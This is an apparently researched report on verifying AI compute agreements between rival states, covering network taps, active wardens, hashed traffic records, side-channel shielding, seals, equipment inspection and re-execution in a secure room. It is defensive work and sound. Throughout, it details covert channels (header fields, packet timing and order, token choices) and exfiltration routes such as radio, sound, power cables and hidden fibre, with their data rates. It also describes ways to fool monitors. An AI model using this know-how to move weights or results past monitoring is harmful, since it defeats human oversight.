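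That is a reason not to make a first agreement depend on shared chips, but not a reason to stop all work on them. The Prover can switch on attestation in its existing chips at little cost, and a false attestation would require a company's help or a successful attack on the hardware. Attestation would add useful evidence as long as the scheme still worked when attestation failed. Small security processors with open designs are a better prospect than complete AI chips because they can be made with older manufacturing processes, and microscopes can inspect the resulting chips more reliably.

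A harder public test would help settle the disagreement. The published results in Puschner's dataset cover chips only down to 28 nanometres, and the team chose its changes without trying to exploit look-alike cells. In a harder test, inspectors from rival countries could search for changes planted by experts in a chip made with a current process. If they found nearly all the changes and raised few enough false alarms to investigate, the case for shared chips would be much stronger.

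## Recording what a data centre does

Even if each state relies only on processors it made itself, it still has to check what the other's equipment is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The central component is a *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a data cable so that someone can record or check it. The tap sends the Verifier hashes of all the traffic, and the Prover's own equipment confirms that nothing else goes out with them.

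The team calls the complete device a Secure Gateway Device. The Prover could still run a secret model, but the device would make it hard to get the model's results out of the building without leaving a record that the Prover might later have to explain.

### One request, from arrival to record

Suppose a user asks M, the approved model, to summarise a contract, and M's answer is 120 tokens long.

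1. The request reaches the data centre encrypted, and a gateway inside decrypts it. The Secure Gateway Device sits just behind the gateway, so it handles readable text.
2. The request crosses the device in *packets*, the small blocks in which networks carry data. Each packet has contents and a *header* with delivery information. The device rewrites parts of the header, hashes the contents and passes the packet on to a server running M.
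3. M's answer comes back the same way. Many AI services send each token as soon as it is ready, so this answer might fill 120 packets.
4. A processor that the Verifier trusts hashes the packets in groups. If each group has 150 packets, the first hash covers the whole answer and the first 30 packets of another user's 70-token answer. The second hash starts with the remaining 40.
5. The hashes leave on a separate optical fibre. A glass splitter divides the light, so both sides receive the same hashes, and each side notes the arrival time on its own clock.
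6. The Prover computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them. If the Verifier's processor had slipped a piece of M's weights into its output, the two versions would differ.
7. The Prover stores the packets' contents, with an index of the requests and answers that each hash covers.

Months later, the Verifier can ask to check the first hash. The Prover must then give the contents of those 150 packets to a secure facility, which checks them against the hash without showing them to the Verifier.

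The device hashes only the contents because data centres don't usually keep headers, and the Prover could not reproduce a hash without every bit that went into it. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version and the Prover has to keep the keys. Confidential computing may hide the keys even from the data centre's owner, who then couldn't open the records when challenged.

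### Why glass is easier to trust than a processor

The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. Unlike a processor, fused glass has no logic that could contain a trojan activated by a trigger. Either state can test the splitter by shining light into it and measuring what comes out of each end, and can expect it to behave the same way once installed. Inspectors would still need to check the casing for hidden electronics.

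*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests making such parts easy to swap, so that inspectors could remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory. The Prover has little reason to refuse, because a piece of glass, unlike a used information barrier, stores no secrets.

Cankaya calls the arrangement "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*. A weakness is that two receivers can get the same light but extract different information from it. A malicious hash processor could vary the light's polarisation or delay some pulses very slightly, and an ordinary receiver on the Prover's side might not detect the change.

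The Prover therefore places its own equipment between the hash processor and the outgoing fibre. This equipment turns the light into an electrical signal, then re-sends the hashes with a fresh laser on a fixed schedule, which removes anything hidden in the original light or its timing. The Prover could use this equipment to change the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the re-sent signal to the Verifier's hash processor, which compares it with the hashes it originally sent.

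Some links also need to carry data in only one direction. An *optical isolator* lets light through one way and blocks it the other. The Verifier would send a challenge into the secure facility using a transmitter with no light detector, and the receiver inside would have no laser. The Prover could also watch the link for light travelling backwards.

| Part | What it does | Side it protects |
|---|---|---|
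| Splitter on the outgoing hash link | Shows the Prover everything the Verifier receives | Prover |
| Re-sending of the hashes | Removes signals hidden in the light or its timing | Prover |
| Splitter after the re-sending equipment | Shows whether the Prover altered the hashes | Verifier |
| Isolator on the hash link | Stops the Prover from interfering with the Verifier's copy | Verifier |
| One-way link for challenges | Stops secrets from leaving by the incoming cable | Prover |
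| Rewriting of headers | Removes messages hidden in the Prover's traffic | Verifier |
| Jointly generated random numbers | Stop either side from choosing what goes into the headers | Both |
| Re-sending of the traffic on a schedule | Removes messages hidden in the timing of packets | Verifier |

These comparisons can leak a little information. If the Verifier's processor deliberately produces a wrong hash, the Verifier can learn one bit about the data the processor handled from the resulting alarm. The two states would need to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. They would also need an alarm that neither side could block or fake, and *A system overview* leaves its design as an open question.

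### Messages hidden in ordinary traffic

Suppose the Prover is secretly running N, the untested model, and wants to send out its results. It could hide them in packet header fields that the sender can fill in freely. For example, a computer that opens a connection typically picks a port number from a range of about 28,000, and that choice can carry almost 15 bits. Even one hidden bit per connection, at a thousand connections per second, would carry more than 10 megabytes a day.

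The part of the device that removes these messages is an *active warden*. It overwrites the free fields and keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right program. It can fill unused space with zeros, but port numbers and some other fields must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections. The warden therefore needs random numbers, and whichever side supplied them could use them to send messages of its own.

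Cankaya and colleagues have both sides generate the random numbers together. Suppose the Prover's device picks 1011 and the Verifier's picks 0110. Each device first sends a commitment to its number, and then both reveal their numbers. Combining the numbers by XOR gives 1101, which the warden uses. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly. Without the commitments, the side that revealed its number second could choose it to produce any result it wanted.

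The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, so packets don't have to wait for them. The warden must use them in strict order, and both sides can use splitters to confirm that it does. A side that disliked a result might still refuse to reveal its number, so the agreement would have to treat refusals as faults.

The Prover could also hide information in the timing of packets. The warden prevents most of this by holding packets briefly and releasing them on a schedule. If it releases them every 10 milliseconds on a link that carries 100 gigabits per second, up to about 625,000 small packets fit into each interval. The Prover can still send about 19 bits of hidden information per interval by varying the number of packets.

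The order of the packets can carry far more information. Ten packets for ten different users can be sent in 3,628,800 orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits. The proposed remedy is to send a fixed number of packets per connection in each interval, always in an agreed order. The Prover could still choose when connections open and close.

All the Prover's traffic passes through a warden of this kind. In Cankaya, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the Prover has splitters before and after the device to check that the Verifier isn't editing that traffic. The device could also fail. By Cankaya's figures, a group of 256 chips could earn about $100,000 a day, so an outage that cut off a site with 200,000 chips would cost nearly $80 million a day. Cankaya expects spare hardware to make the taps reliable enough. A bypass cable would be simpler, but it would give the Prover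 an excuse to switch off the monitoring.

### What the hashes could give away

The Verifier could try to recover the text behind a hash by guessing. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the Verifier could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and use the resulting hashes to look up every answer the data centre gave.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate how many tokens each hash should cover to prevent this. A specialised chip of the kind used to mine Bitcoin can compute about 200 trillion hashes per second, or 5.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> in a month. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, there are 1,000<sup>*n*</sup> possible texts of *n* tokens, so one chip could try every text of up to six tokens in a month. The team suggests that each hash cover at least ten tokens.

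Ten tokens may be too few, because some of the 1,000 plausible tokens are far more likely than others and the Verifier could use a language model to choose which to try first. If 16 guesses per token were enough for a predictable passage, ten tokens would take about a trillion guesses, which the same chip could make in a fraction of a second. The team's other suggestion, hashing a hundred packets together, is much safer. The packets may also contain details the Verifier can't easily guess, such as exact times, but the two states should not rely on that.

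### How much the Prover would have to store

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much storage a site with 100,000 NVIDIA Hopper chips would need. They assume that every chip produces 2,000 tokens per second all year, and that each token is sent in its own packet of about 200 bytes of text, most of it packaging around the token. They ignore users' prompts, which they expect to take up much less space.

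The site would then send out 200 million packets per second. With one hash per packet, the Verifier would store about 200 petabytes of hashes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The Prover would store about 1,260 petabytes of text. At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, the Prover's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

That price covers one copy on bare disks and excludes servers, electricity and spares. In other respects the estimate is deliberately high. Putting 150 packets under each hash would cut the Verifier's storage to about 1.3 petabytes, and the Prover could save space by compressing the text or rebuilding the packaging when needed.

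However, larger groups increase the computation needed for each challenge. If a single hash covered a whole month, the Verifier could check one answer only if someone re-ran the entire month's work. The estimate also applies only to sites that answer users' requests with text. A site used for training would bring in large datasets and send out finished models.

### Taps at the edge and taps between chips

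Traffic in and out of a data centre is small compared with the traffic inside it. Cankaya compares the options for groups of 256 chips, each group costing about $12 million including its share of the building:

| Position of the tap | Traffic per 256 chips | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | About 0.77 gigabits per second when serving text | About 0.01% | Users' requests, operators' instructions and everything sent out |
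| Between chips and storage | Up to 25,600 gigabits per second, with a much lower average | 0.3–0.5% in the main text, 0.6–0.75% in the detailed calculation | Which models and datasets the chips load, and when they save their work |
| Between chips | Up to 204,800 gigabits per second between groups | 0.2–1.5% | Samples of the numbers that chips exchange during a computation |

Cankaya's estimate for the edge allows for 100 times the outgoing traffic expected from text alone, which would be about 600 gigabits per second for a site with 200,000 chips. The taps would need about 150 *field-programmable gate arrays* (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, at $5,000 each. With 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, the parts would cost $885,000. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 200,000 chips, cost $9.3 billion.

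The factor of 100 is a guess, because Cankaya had no data on what real AI data centres send and receive. The price leaves out the guards, cameras and sealed rooms needed to make sure all traffic goes through the taps. But even if the parts cost ten times as much, they would come to only 0.1% of the price of the site, so cost is unlikely to prevent states from installing taps at the edge.

FPGAs also have a security advantage over chips made for a single purpose. A dishonest factory worker doesn't know what circuit the buyer will later load, so they would find it harder to plant a trojan that interferes with that circuit. But the connections at the edge of the chip are fixed, so an attacker could still target those.

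Recording all traffic between chips is impractical, so Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fibre between groups, with an optical switch that connects one fibre at a time, chosen at random, to the recording equipment. Capturing 0.01% of the traffic would produce about 20 gigabits per second, and the parts would cost about $25,000 per group.

Such a small sample can still be useful. When many groups of chips train one model, they repeatedly exchange *gradients*, long lists of numbers that show how to adjust the weights. Each list is practically unique to a particular model and batch of data. The Prover can't predict which fibre the switch will select, so it would have to be ready to explain any of its traffic.

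Splitters divert some of the light, though, and fast links can tolerate little loss. A splitter that diverts a tenth of the light would make some links fail more often. Many short links also use a type of fibre that Cankaya thinks is unsuitable for splitters, and replacing the transceivers on those links accounts for much of the higher cost estimate.

Production could also be a bottleneck. Epoch AI expects the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents by 2027. With one optical switch for every 256 chips, these would need about 390,000 switches, while manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023.

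A more serious gap is that chips in the same rack often communicate over copper wires, which glass splitters can't tap. A copper tap has to read the electrical signal and send it on. Developing one would probably require the chip company's help, and Cankaya expects at least a year of work before anyone could manufacture it. Racks are also getting bigger, and Cankaya believes a single rack of NVIDIA's planned NVL576 could train a model at the early-2026 frontier. Taps between racks would then miss the computation, so the Verifier would depend on the taps at the edge and at the storage.

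These limits suggest starting with the edge, then adding storage, and then sampling the traffic between chips where the hardware allows it. Cankaya recommends the same order.

### What engineers have built

Several of the components are already used for easier jobs. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, records trading traffic with dozens of FPGA-based taps. The German company Infodas sells an FPGA network card approved for secret German, EU and NATO networks. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden called NetWarden on a programmable network switch. But in each case the system's owner can trust the device, so these examples don't show whether two rivals could share one.

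The Secure Gateway Device exists only as a design and a Python simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second. A single 100-gigabit link carries about 2,600 times as much. Dedicated hardware should be far faster, and other engineers have built taps and wardens that work at full speed. But a software simulation can't test the lasers, splitters and receivers, where a malicious device might hide signals. *A system overview* reports that nobody has yet built an active warden directly into an FPGA's circuits.

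Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a relatively small amount for parts. It could consist of one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking the records, which would be enough to show that the parts work together. Showing that the device was secure would also require skilled attackers to try to defeat it.

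Some of this work has begun. The engineering firm Amodo is creating a pilot that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace*, published after AI industry leaders called for such tools in July 2026. Amodo is also working on tap design and ways to hash packets. *A system overview* says the firm is investigating whether splitters work at the speeds of modern chip links, which will largely decide whether taps inside data centres are practical.

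Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. The attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including failures. This is better than letting developers test their own equipment.

Amodo has also experimented with wiping memory to remove secret models that a tap can't detect. The Verifier could require the Prover to fill a server's memory with random data, overwriting any model stored there, and then ask for randomly chosen parts of the data to check that the Prover had done so. *Memory Wipes* estimates, based on Amodo's tests on H200 servers, that a full wipe of a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow. Leaving out the disks would cut this to about 43 minutes, but a hidden model could then survive on them.

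The field is still small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an August report for TIME, described "a small group of engineers" working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Amodo's account describes a pilot in progress and separate experiments, but no working system that two rival states have accepted.

### What a perfect tap would miss

A tap records only what goes through it, so the Prover could avoid it with a hidden cable, a radio signal or a disk in an employee's bag. Even if those routes were closed, secret work could continue inside the building. The design doesn't limit hidden messages in incoming traffic, because users can type anything. The Prover could therefore disguise instructions for N as ordinary requests to M.

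Getting the results out would be harder, but some results are very short. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine hardware failures a day at a site with 200,000 chips. If the Prover could choose where each failure cut off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, it could send about 13 bits per failure, or roughly 1,200 bits a day. That is too little to copy a model but enough to send an encryption key or a yes-or-no answer to an important question.

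M's answers could carry far more. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token, and the Prover could use those choices to encode a message to an accomplice posing as a customer. Re-running the model exposes most such tampering, but the same computation can give slightly different results on different equipment, so checkers have to allow some leeway. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second:

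200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leave the site in less than three days, even with every packet properly hashed. The calculation assumes that the site is fully busy and that the Prover controls all the answers. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that all hidden channels through edge taps could together carry only about 100 bits per second if the states constrain them tightly. The same theft would then take about 2,500 years. Cankaya calls the 100-bit figure a rough estimate that needs testing. Keeping the capacity that low would depend largely on whether checkers can reproduce M's answers exactly.

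The Verifier also has to work out what the recorded traffic means. The Prover's index might list a file as weather data when it contains training data for N, or attribute an answer to M when N produced it. The hashes would match in both cases, so someone has to run M again on the same request to find out whether M produced the answer.

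## Sealing and inspecting the site

Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards and sensors force all traffic through their gateway device, but leave others to work out how. MIRI's technical governance team addressed that problem in its May 2026 survey of side channels. The survey covers the hardest case, in which a state owns the building, wants to evade the taps, and may have hidden equipment inside its own servers.

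### Routes around the taps

Most of the data rates below come from laboratory experiments that MIRI collected. The cooling water and power cable figures are estimates, and the last two rows describe ordinary equipment.

| Route | Possible data rate | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | 100,000 bits per second through a 15 cm concrete wall | Metal enclosures, jamming, listening |
| Sound in air | 800,000 bits per second over 0.7 metres | Metal sheets, listening, searches |
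| Vibration in solids | 17 million bits per second through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps between racks, vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Cooling water, carrying sound or electrical signals | Hundreds of thousands of bits per second or more | An open tank that breaks the column of water |
| Power cables | Several million bits per second | Filters, jamming |
| Hidden optical fibre | 100 billion bits per second on a standard link | Searches, control of every fibre that crosses the boundary |
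| People carrying devices | Terabytes per trip | Guards, cameras, searches |

Some of the experiments used clean, flat surfaces and very short distances, so the same equipment might do worse in a crowded data hall. But a state could probably build better equipment than a university could.

Two of the routes, radio and power cables, need no hidden hardware. The radio experiment used ordinary memory chips, and another team sent 1,000 bits per second through a power cable using only software that varied a processor's workload. If time were short, MIRI would block these two routes first.

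Other routes are inherently slow, and MIRI leaves them open. Magnetic fields, for example, can pass through a metal cage, but only at low frequencies, and in one experiment they carried just 40 bits per second over 1.5 metres.

### A low ceiling instead of zero

MIRI argues that the Verifier should limit leaks to a few thousand bits per second rather than try to stop them all. This limit would be far cheaper to enforce than a total block, and it would still prevent the violations that need a lot of data.

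The physics comes from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which any signal can carry data through noise:

*C* = *B* log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. No transmitter or receiver can exceed this limit. The Verifier has little control over *B*, but it can reduce *S*/*N* by weakening the signal or adding noise.

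Suppose the Verifier wants to hold a band 1 gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second. Then *C*/*B* is one millionth, and:

*S*/*N* = 2<sup>0.000001</sup> − 1 ≈ 0.00000069

The signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, which is about 62 decibels (dB) below it, since every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

A ceiling of 5,000 bits per second would make it very slow to steal a model. The 70-gigabyte model mentioned earlier has 70 billion weights at one byte each, or 560 billion bits:

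560,000,000,000 / 5,000 = 112 million seconds ≈ 3.5 years

Transferring a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years. The ceiling would also prevent the Prover from secretly training one model across several sites, because the sites would have to keep exchanging updates. Even if an update used only one bit per weight, a single exchange for the 70-billion-weight model would take more than five months.

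Text is much smaller. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes at most 18 bits, so 5,000 bits per second could carry about 280 tokens per second, or 24 million a day. This is negligible compared with the 400 million tokens per second that a busy site with 200,000 chips might produce. But a Prover secretly running N, the untested model, to design weapons or do AI research might want only a few pages of results. So although the ceiling works well against theft and mass deployment, it works poorly against secret work that produces short results.

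A ceiling that is low enough for one part of a site may be too high for the whole site. MIRI's example draws a boundary around each unit of eight server racks, which together hold 576 chips. A site with 200,000 chips would have about 350 such units. If each leaked 5,000 bits per second and the Prover could collect all the signals, it could extract the 70-billion-weight model in less than four days. The states would need to set a limit for the whole site, and either divide it among the units or put a second barrier around the building.

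### Metal, filters and noise

Steel blocks radio waves very well. At the frequency of the memory-chip experiment, each 7 micrometres of mild steel absorbs about 9 dB, so a sheet one millimetre thick would in theory absorb more than 1,200 dB. Real enclosures leak through their doors, cables, pipes and air vents. Some enclosures built to an NSA specification achieve 100 dB in tests, but an AI rack needs far more power and cooling air than the equipment they usually hold. MIRI suggests a cheaper sheet-metal box in which every opening leads into a duct with at least two right-angled bends.

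Power cables need filters that let the slow alternation of mains electricity through and block faster signals. These filters typically let through frequencies up to several thousand hertz. If a filter leaves 10,000 hertz of bandwidth and a signal there is 100 times stronger than the noise, one cable can carry about 67,000 bits per second. MIRI's eight-rack unit has 64 such cables, which together could carry more than 4 million bits per second. MIRI thinks jamming could cut each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would still use up 3,200 bits of a 5,000-bit allowance.

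A jammer transmits random noise that the Prover can't predict and subtract. This noise could also prevent the Verifier's own sensors from detecting a hidden transmitter. To avoid this, the jammer can pause at unpredictable moments, so briefly that the transmitter can't stop before the sensor detects it. Alternatively, the jammer can run continuously and share its random sequence with the sensor, which subtracts the noise. Engineers have removed 39 dB of noise this way with ordinary radio equipment.

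MIRI's calculation treats the enclosure's weakening of the signal and the jammer's added noise as separate benefits. That is correct for a receiver in a neighbouring rack, with metal between it and the transmitter. But MIRI places the jammer inside the enclosure, so a receiver outside would get both the signal and the jamming through the same wall, which would weaken them about equally. Thicker metal would therefore not lower the signal-to-noise ratio until the signal and the jamming had both faded into the natural background noise.

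Outside the enclosure, much depends on how weak a signal the sensors can detect. To be 62 dB weaker than a one-watt jammer, a hidden transmitter would have to stay below about 0.7 millionths of a watt, so the sensors would need to detect anything stronger. Subtracting 39 dB of the jamming would still leave noise about 200 times stronger than a signal at that limit, so the sensors would have to average over time or measure during pauses in the jamming.

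Sound is easier to stop because it loses about 99.99% of its energy at a boundary between air and metal, and an AI server has no legitimate use for an ultrasonic transmitter. To stop sound travelling through the pipes, MIRI would let the cooling water fall through air into a transparent tank inside the enclosure. The drop would also expose any cable hidden in the pipe. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if anyone tunnelled in and drilled upwards.

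Optical fibre is thinner than a millimetre and can be hidden inside almost any solid object, so inspectors have to search for it. The Verifier also has to make sure the permitted fibres carry no extra signals. The safest method is to re-send everything with a new laser at the boundary, as the gateway device does with its hashes. This takes a handful of transceivers for a unit that only serves users, but hundreds for one that takes part in large training runs, which adds several per cent to the cost of the servers.

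The Verifier's own sensors can leak information. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, a September 2026 paper based on measurements of an NVIDIA H200 chip, treats power use as a way for a Verifier to identify what a chip is running. A rival could learn more from the same readings than the Prover agreed to reveal. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the sensors that guard the boundary therefore send the Verifier only an alarm.

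### What secure-room standards assume

Governments have protected rooms against eavesdropping for decades. *TEMPEST* is the American code name for work on stray signals from electronic equipment, and a *SCIF* (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility) is a room approved for the most sensitive intelligence.

Many of the building rules are public. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) specifies the layers of wallboard, the spacing of the screws and how quickly guards must respond to an alarm. But the TEMPEST specialist who decides which radio shielding a room needs uses classified threat lists.

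The limits on stray signals are mostly secret too. Cryptome's *NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92* (1999) reproduces the main American test standard as the NSA released it, with about half of its 172 pages blacked out. The NSA released parts of only two of the 22 documents requested. NIST's glossary entry *TEMPEST certified equipment or system* lists three levels of certified equipment, and the trade website Test & Measurement Tips reports that the tests cover distances of 1, 20 and 100 metres. Neither gives the permitted signal strengths. China could hardly rely on limits it isn't allowed to read, so two rivals would need to write and publish their own.

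A more basic difficulty is that these standards, like the draft SL5 standard, are written for an owner who wants to keep a secret. The aim of the U.S. Air Force's *AFSSI 7700*, an instruction on emission security, is to contain revealing signals within an "inspectable space", an area where the owner could find and remove an eavesdropper. In a verification scheme, the owner wants to receive the signal and can put a receiver in the next room, well inside the area that a SCIF's designers would treat as safe. Equipment that passed a test for accidental emissions may still contain a transmitter that somebody switches on later.

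The owner of a SCIF also controls its construction. For SCIFs in the riskiest foreign countries, the American specification requires US citizens with top-secret clearances to finish the walls. If inspectors can't check a material, buyers have to choose it from a shop's existing stock, without warning the supplier or mentioning a SCIF. If an escort loses sight of such a shipment, the builders can't use it.

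A new US embassy office building in Moscow shows why these precautions are needed. *Learning from the Enemy*, an NSA history (Maneki, 2012), describes how the United States began the building in 1979, found it riddled with bugs and eventually rejected it. An AI Verifier would start in a similar position, because the Prover has already built the data centre. It could still use random purchasing for the parts it adds, such as filters and metal sheets.

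Secure rooms are also slow to build. According to the Security Industry Association (2026), a January 2025 memorandum set a deadline of the end of 2028 for American secure rooms to meet the current rules. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, expect many existing rooms to need a complete rebuild, and estimate that approval alone takes 12 to 18 months. An AI agreement would have to cover whole data centres, preferably within months.

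### Guards, cameras and seals

Every barrier described so far fails if the Prover can alter it without being detected. *A system overview* therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the cabling of the taps, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Inspectors would make surprise checks of other components, such as the optical parts, the sensors and any seals. MIRI suggests using guards from several countries, who would also watch one another.

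Much of the inspection work could be simple. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on looking, counting, using tape measures and tipping cans to feel their weight, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). They use radiation detectors and laboratory samples to find subtler violations, and leave unattended equipment where people can't safely stay. At a data centre, inspectors could count racks, trace cables and compare a building's inside and outside measurements to look for hidden rooms.

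A seal is meant to show that somebody has opened something, not to keep them out, so it has to be hard to copy. MIRI proposes casting a device's electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles. The Verifier records the random pattern of the particles, which would be very hard to reproduce after drilling into the resin. Sealing a device against one side hides it from the other, but clear resin partly solves this problem because the Prover can look inside for a hidden transmitter. However, neither side can see inside the chips, and the seal doesn't protect against changes made before the resin set.

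*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* describes an experiment that sealed a whole room with radio waves. The waves bounce around the room and off adjustable mirrors, producing a pattern that depends on the position of everything inside. An inspector who recorded the patterns in advance can later choose a mirror setting from far away and check that the response matches the recording. The system detected movements of a few millimetres and needed no tamper-resistant sensor on site. It suits a store of warheads, where nothing should move, better than a data hall, where technicians replace parts every day. It might work for a locked room of spare or switched-off chips.

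*A system overview* doesn't rely on seals alone. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, be able to guarantee that a highly capable state hasn't tampered with unguarded hardware. A state could also practise on copies of a seal until its forgeries passed inspection.

### Taking the equipment apart

American security teams inspected the old American embassy in Moscow for years without finding the transmitters hidden in its electric typewriters. Soviet agents had planted these bugs from 1976 onward to record what secretaries typed and send it out by radio.

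Maneki explains that the Soviets could switch the bugs off by remote control when inspectors were nearby. The transmissions were very short and used the same frequencies as local television stations. In 1978 a technician X-rayed some typewriters, but only the parts connected with the power supply, because he assumed a bug would draw its electricity there, when in fact the bugs of that time ran on batteries.

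The United States found the Soviet bugs in its typewriters only after an ally discovered a bug in its own embassy. In 1984 the NSA replaced the equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and took about 11 tons of the old equipment home, where some 25 people X-rayed it and took it apart. In July a technician noticed an extra coil in a typewriter's switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and found a bug inside a metal bar that looked solid, which he put down to luck. The searchers eventually found 16 bugged typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad.

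Permanent sensors would have made the Soviet method harder, because a transmitter that is switched off whenever someone is listening can't send anything under constant monitoring. But the typewriter incident mainly supports MIRI's argument for taking samples of equipment to a laboratory. Inspectors there have time, better instruments and known good examples for comparison, and the owner can't be sure what they will find.

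MIRI's least invasive inspections would cover most of a site. An inspector might put a jammer inside an enclosure and measure how much of its signal leaks out. Opening a server interrupts its work but can reveal undeclared disks or radio parts. The most thorough inspection destroys the equipment, and MIRI is unsure whether even this would give the inspector an advantage over a state that had hidden something deep in a component. Finding a hardware trojan inside a chip is even harder.

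Destroying a sample of ten racks would also cost up to $40 million, at MIRI's price of $4 million per rack. A site with 200,000 chips has about 2,800 racks, and if 2.5% of those racks contained a hidden device, a sample of ten would have only about a 22% chance of including one. Inspectors could afford larger samples if they destroyed only the parts where a device would be easiest to hide. The Prover would also want to wipe or keep any disks that held secrets, but inspectors would be looking for undeclared disks, among other things.

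### How far to trust the cost estimate

MIRI estimates that the materials for each eight-rack unit would cost $35,000 to $150,000, about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. For a site with 200,000 chips, the total would be $12 million to $52 million, so one destructive inspection of ten racks could cost as much as all the shielding. The estimate excludes inspections and guards, and the guards would be a permanent expense.

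The cost estimate is based on three weeks of research, and nobody built anything. The prices assume mass production, but manufacturers now assemble the best power filters largely by hand. For the low end of the range, MIRI added up the cost of a filter's main components and doubled the total to allow for assembly and testing.

Even if the materials cost ten times as much, they would come to only 1% to 5% of the price of the racks. *A system overview* suggests that states would accept a total below 10%, and ideally below 1%. The effectiveness of the defences is much more uncertain than their price. *A system overview* lists jamming combined with listening, mass-produced filters and tamper-evident enclosures as open problems. An electrical engineering team could test the first with fairly ordinary parts. A fuller test would be to enclose one working unit and pay skilled attackers to try to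 run undeclared work on it and get the results out.

### A much stricter room

Under the schemes described so far, the Prover sometimes has to bring secret records into a room where equipment checks them. Some of that equipment belongs to the Verifier and handles model weights, training data and users' messages in readable form, so it is now the Prover who worries about hidden signals.

A ceiling of 5,000 bits per second would be useless here, because a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a twentieth of a second. Even a few bits can matter, since the Verifier's equipment is programmable and can select the most useful bits to send. A single bit could reveal, for example, whether the Prover has trained a model on military data.

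A limit of one bit a day would be closer to what the Prover needs. By the Shannon–Hartley formula, holding a 1 gigahertz band to that rate requires a signal about 141 dB below the noise, nearly 80 dB weaker than in the 62 dB case. The states would also have to limit the total over the life of the agreement because, at one bit a day, a device could send a 256-bit key in less than nine months.

The room can be small, perhaps only three server racks according to *A system overview*, so the states could use thick shielding, constant guards and long inspections that would be impractical across a whole data centre. Secure-room standards also fit better here, because the owner of the building now wants to keep the secrets in. They don't cover everything, since a SCIF doesn't normally contain computers installed by a rival. *A system overview* leaves open how to bring in electricity safely, and whether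 every data centre should have its own room. A room at every site would avoid moving secret records between sites, but each extra room is another place where secrets could leak.

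## Checking the records without exposing secrets

After some months of monitoring, the Verifier has a long list of hashes, and the Prover has the traffic they were computed from. To check whether the Prover's account of that traffic is true, someone has to open some of the records and repeat the work they describe, but the Verifier is not allowed to read them.

### One challenge, from hash to verdict

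*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes checking the records in a small isolated room inside the Prover's data centre. For example, the Verifier might randomly pick the hash that covers M's summary of the contract.

1. The Verifier sends its choice into the room over a one-way link. Since a hash may cover only part of an answer, it can ask for a run of neighbouring hashes.
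2. The Prover supplies the packets behind those hashes, its index entries for them, and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. Splitters pass identical copies to at least three sets of computers. The Prover trusts one set, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party provides the last. Each set comes from different suppliers.
4. Each set hashes the packets to confirm that they are the ones the tap recorded, then reassembles the request and the answer.
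5. Each set runs M on the request and compares the result with the recorded answer. It also runs agreed programs that test whether the work obeyed the rules.
6. The three sets compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves on a fibre that both sides can watch. For a clean record, it may consist only of the hashes that the Verifier asked about.

The room needs the strict leakage limits described in the previous section.

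Re-executing M takes powerful AI chips, which are too complex to trust, while the simple devices that a state can trust are too slow. The proposal therefore has a small trusted device send the inputs to the AI chips and compare their answer with the one the Prover recorded. The device keeps the recorded answer from the chips because a dishonest chip could just repeat it. However, the Prover supplies the inputs and might hide the recorded answer in them for a chip it had tampered with, so the Verifier would still be safer with AI chips from its own side.

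A challenge can go wrong in three ways. If the Prover can't produce the packets, or they don't match the hash, it fails outright. If the packets match but the computation gives a different answer, the Prover may have lied about the work or the settings, or something may have broken. If the three sets of computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the two states have to investigate.

The states can also test old records with new software, so a Prover that cheats today has to avoid detection by next year's programs as well as the current ones. This deters cheating only if the penalty would still matter by then.

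### How many records to check

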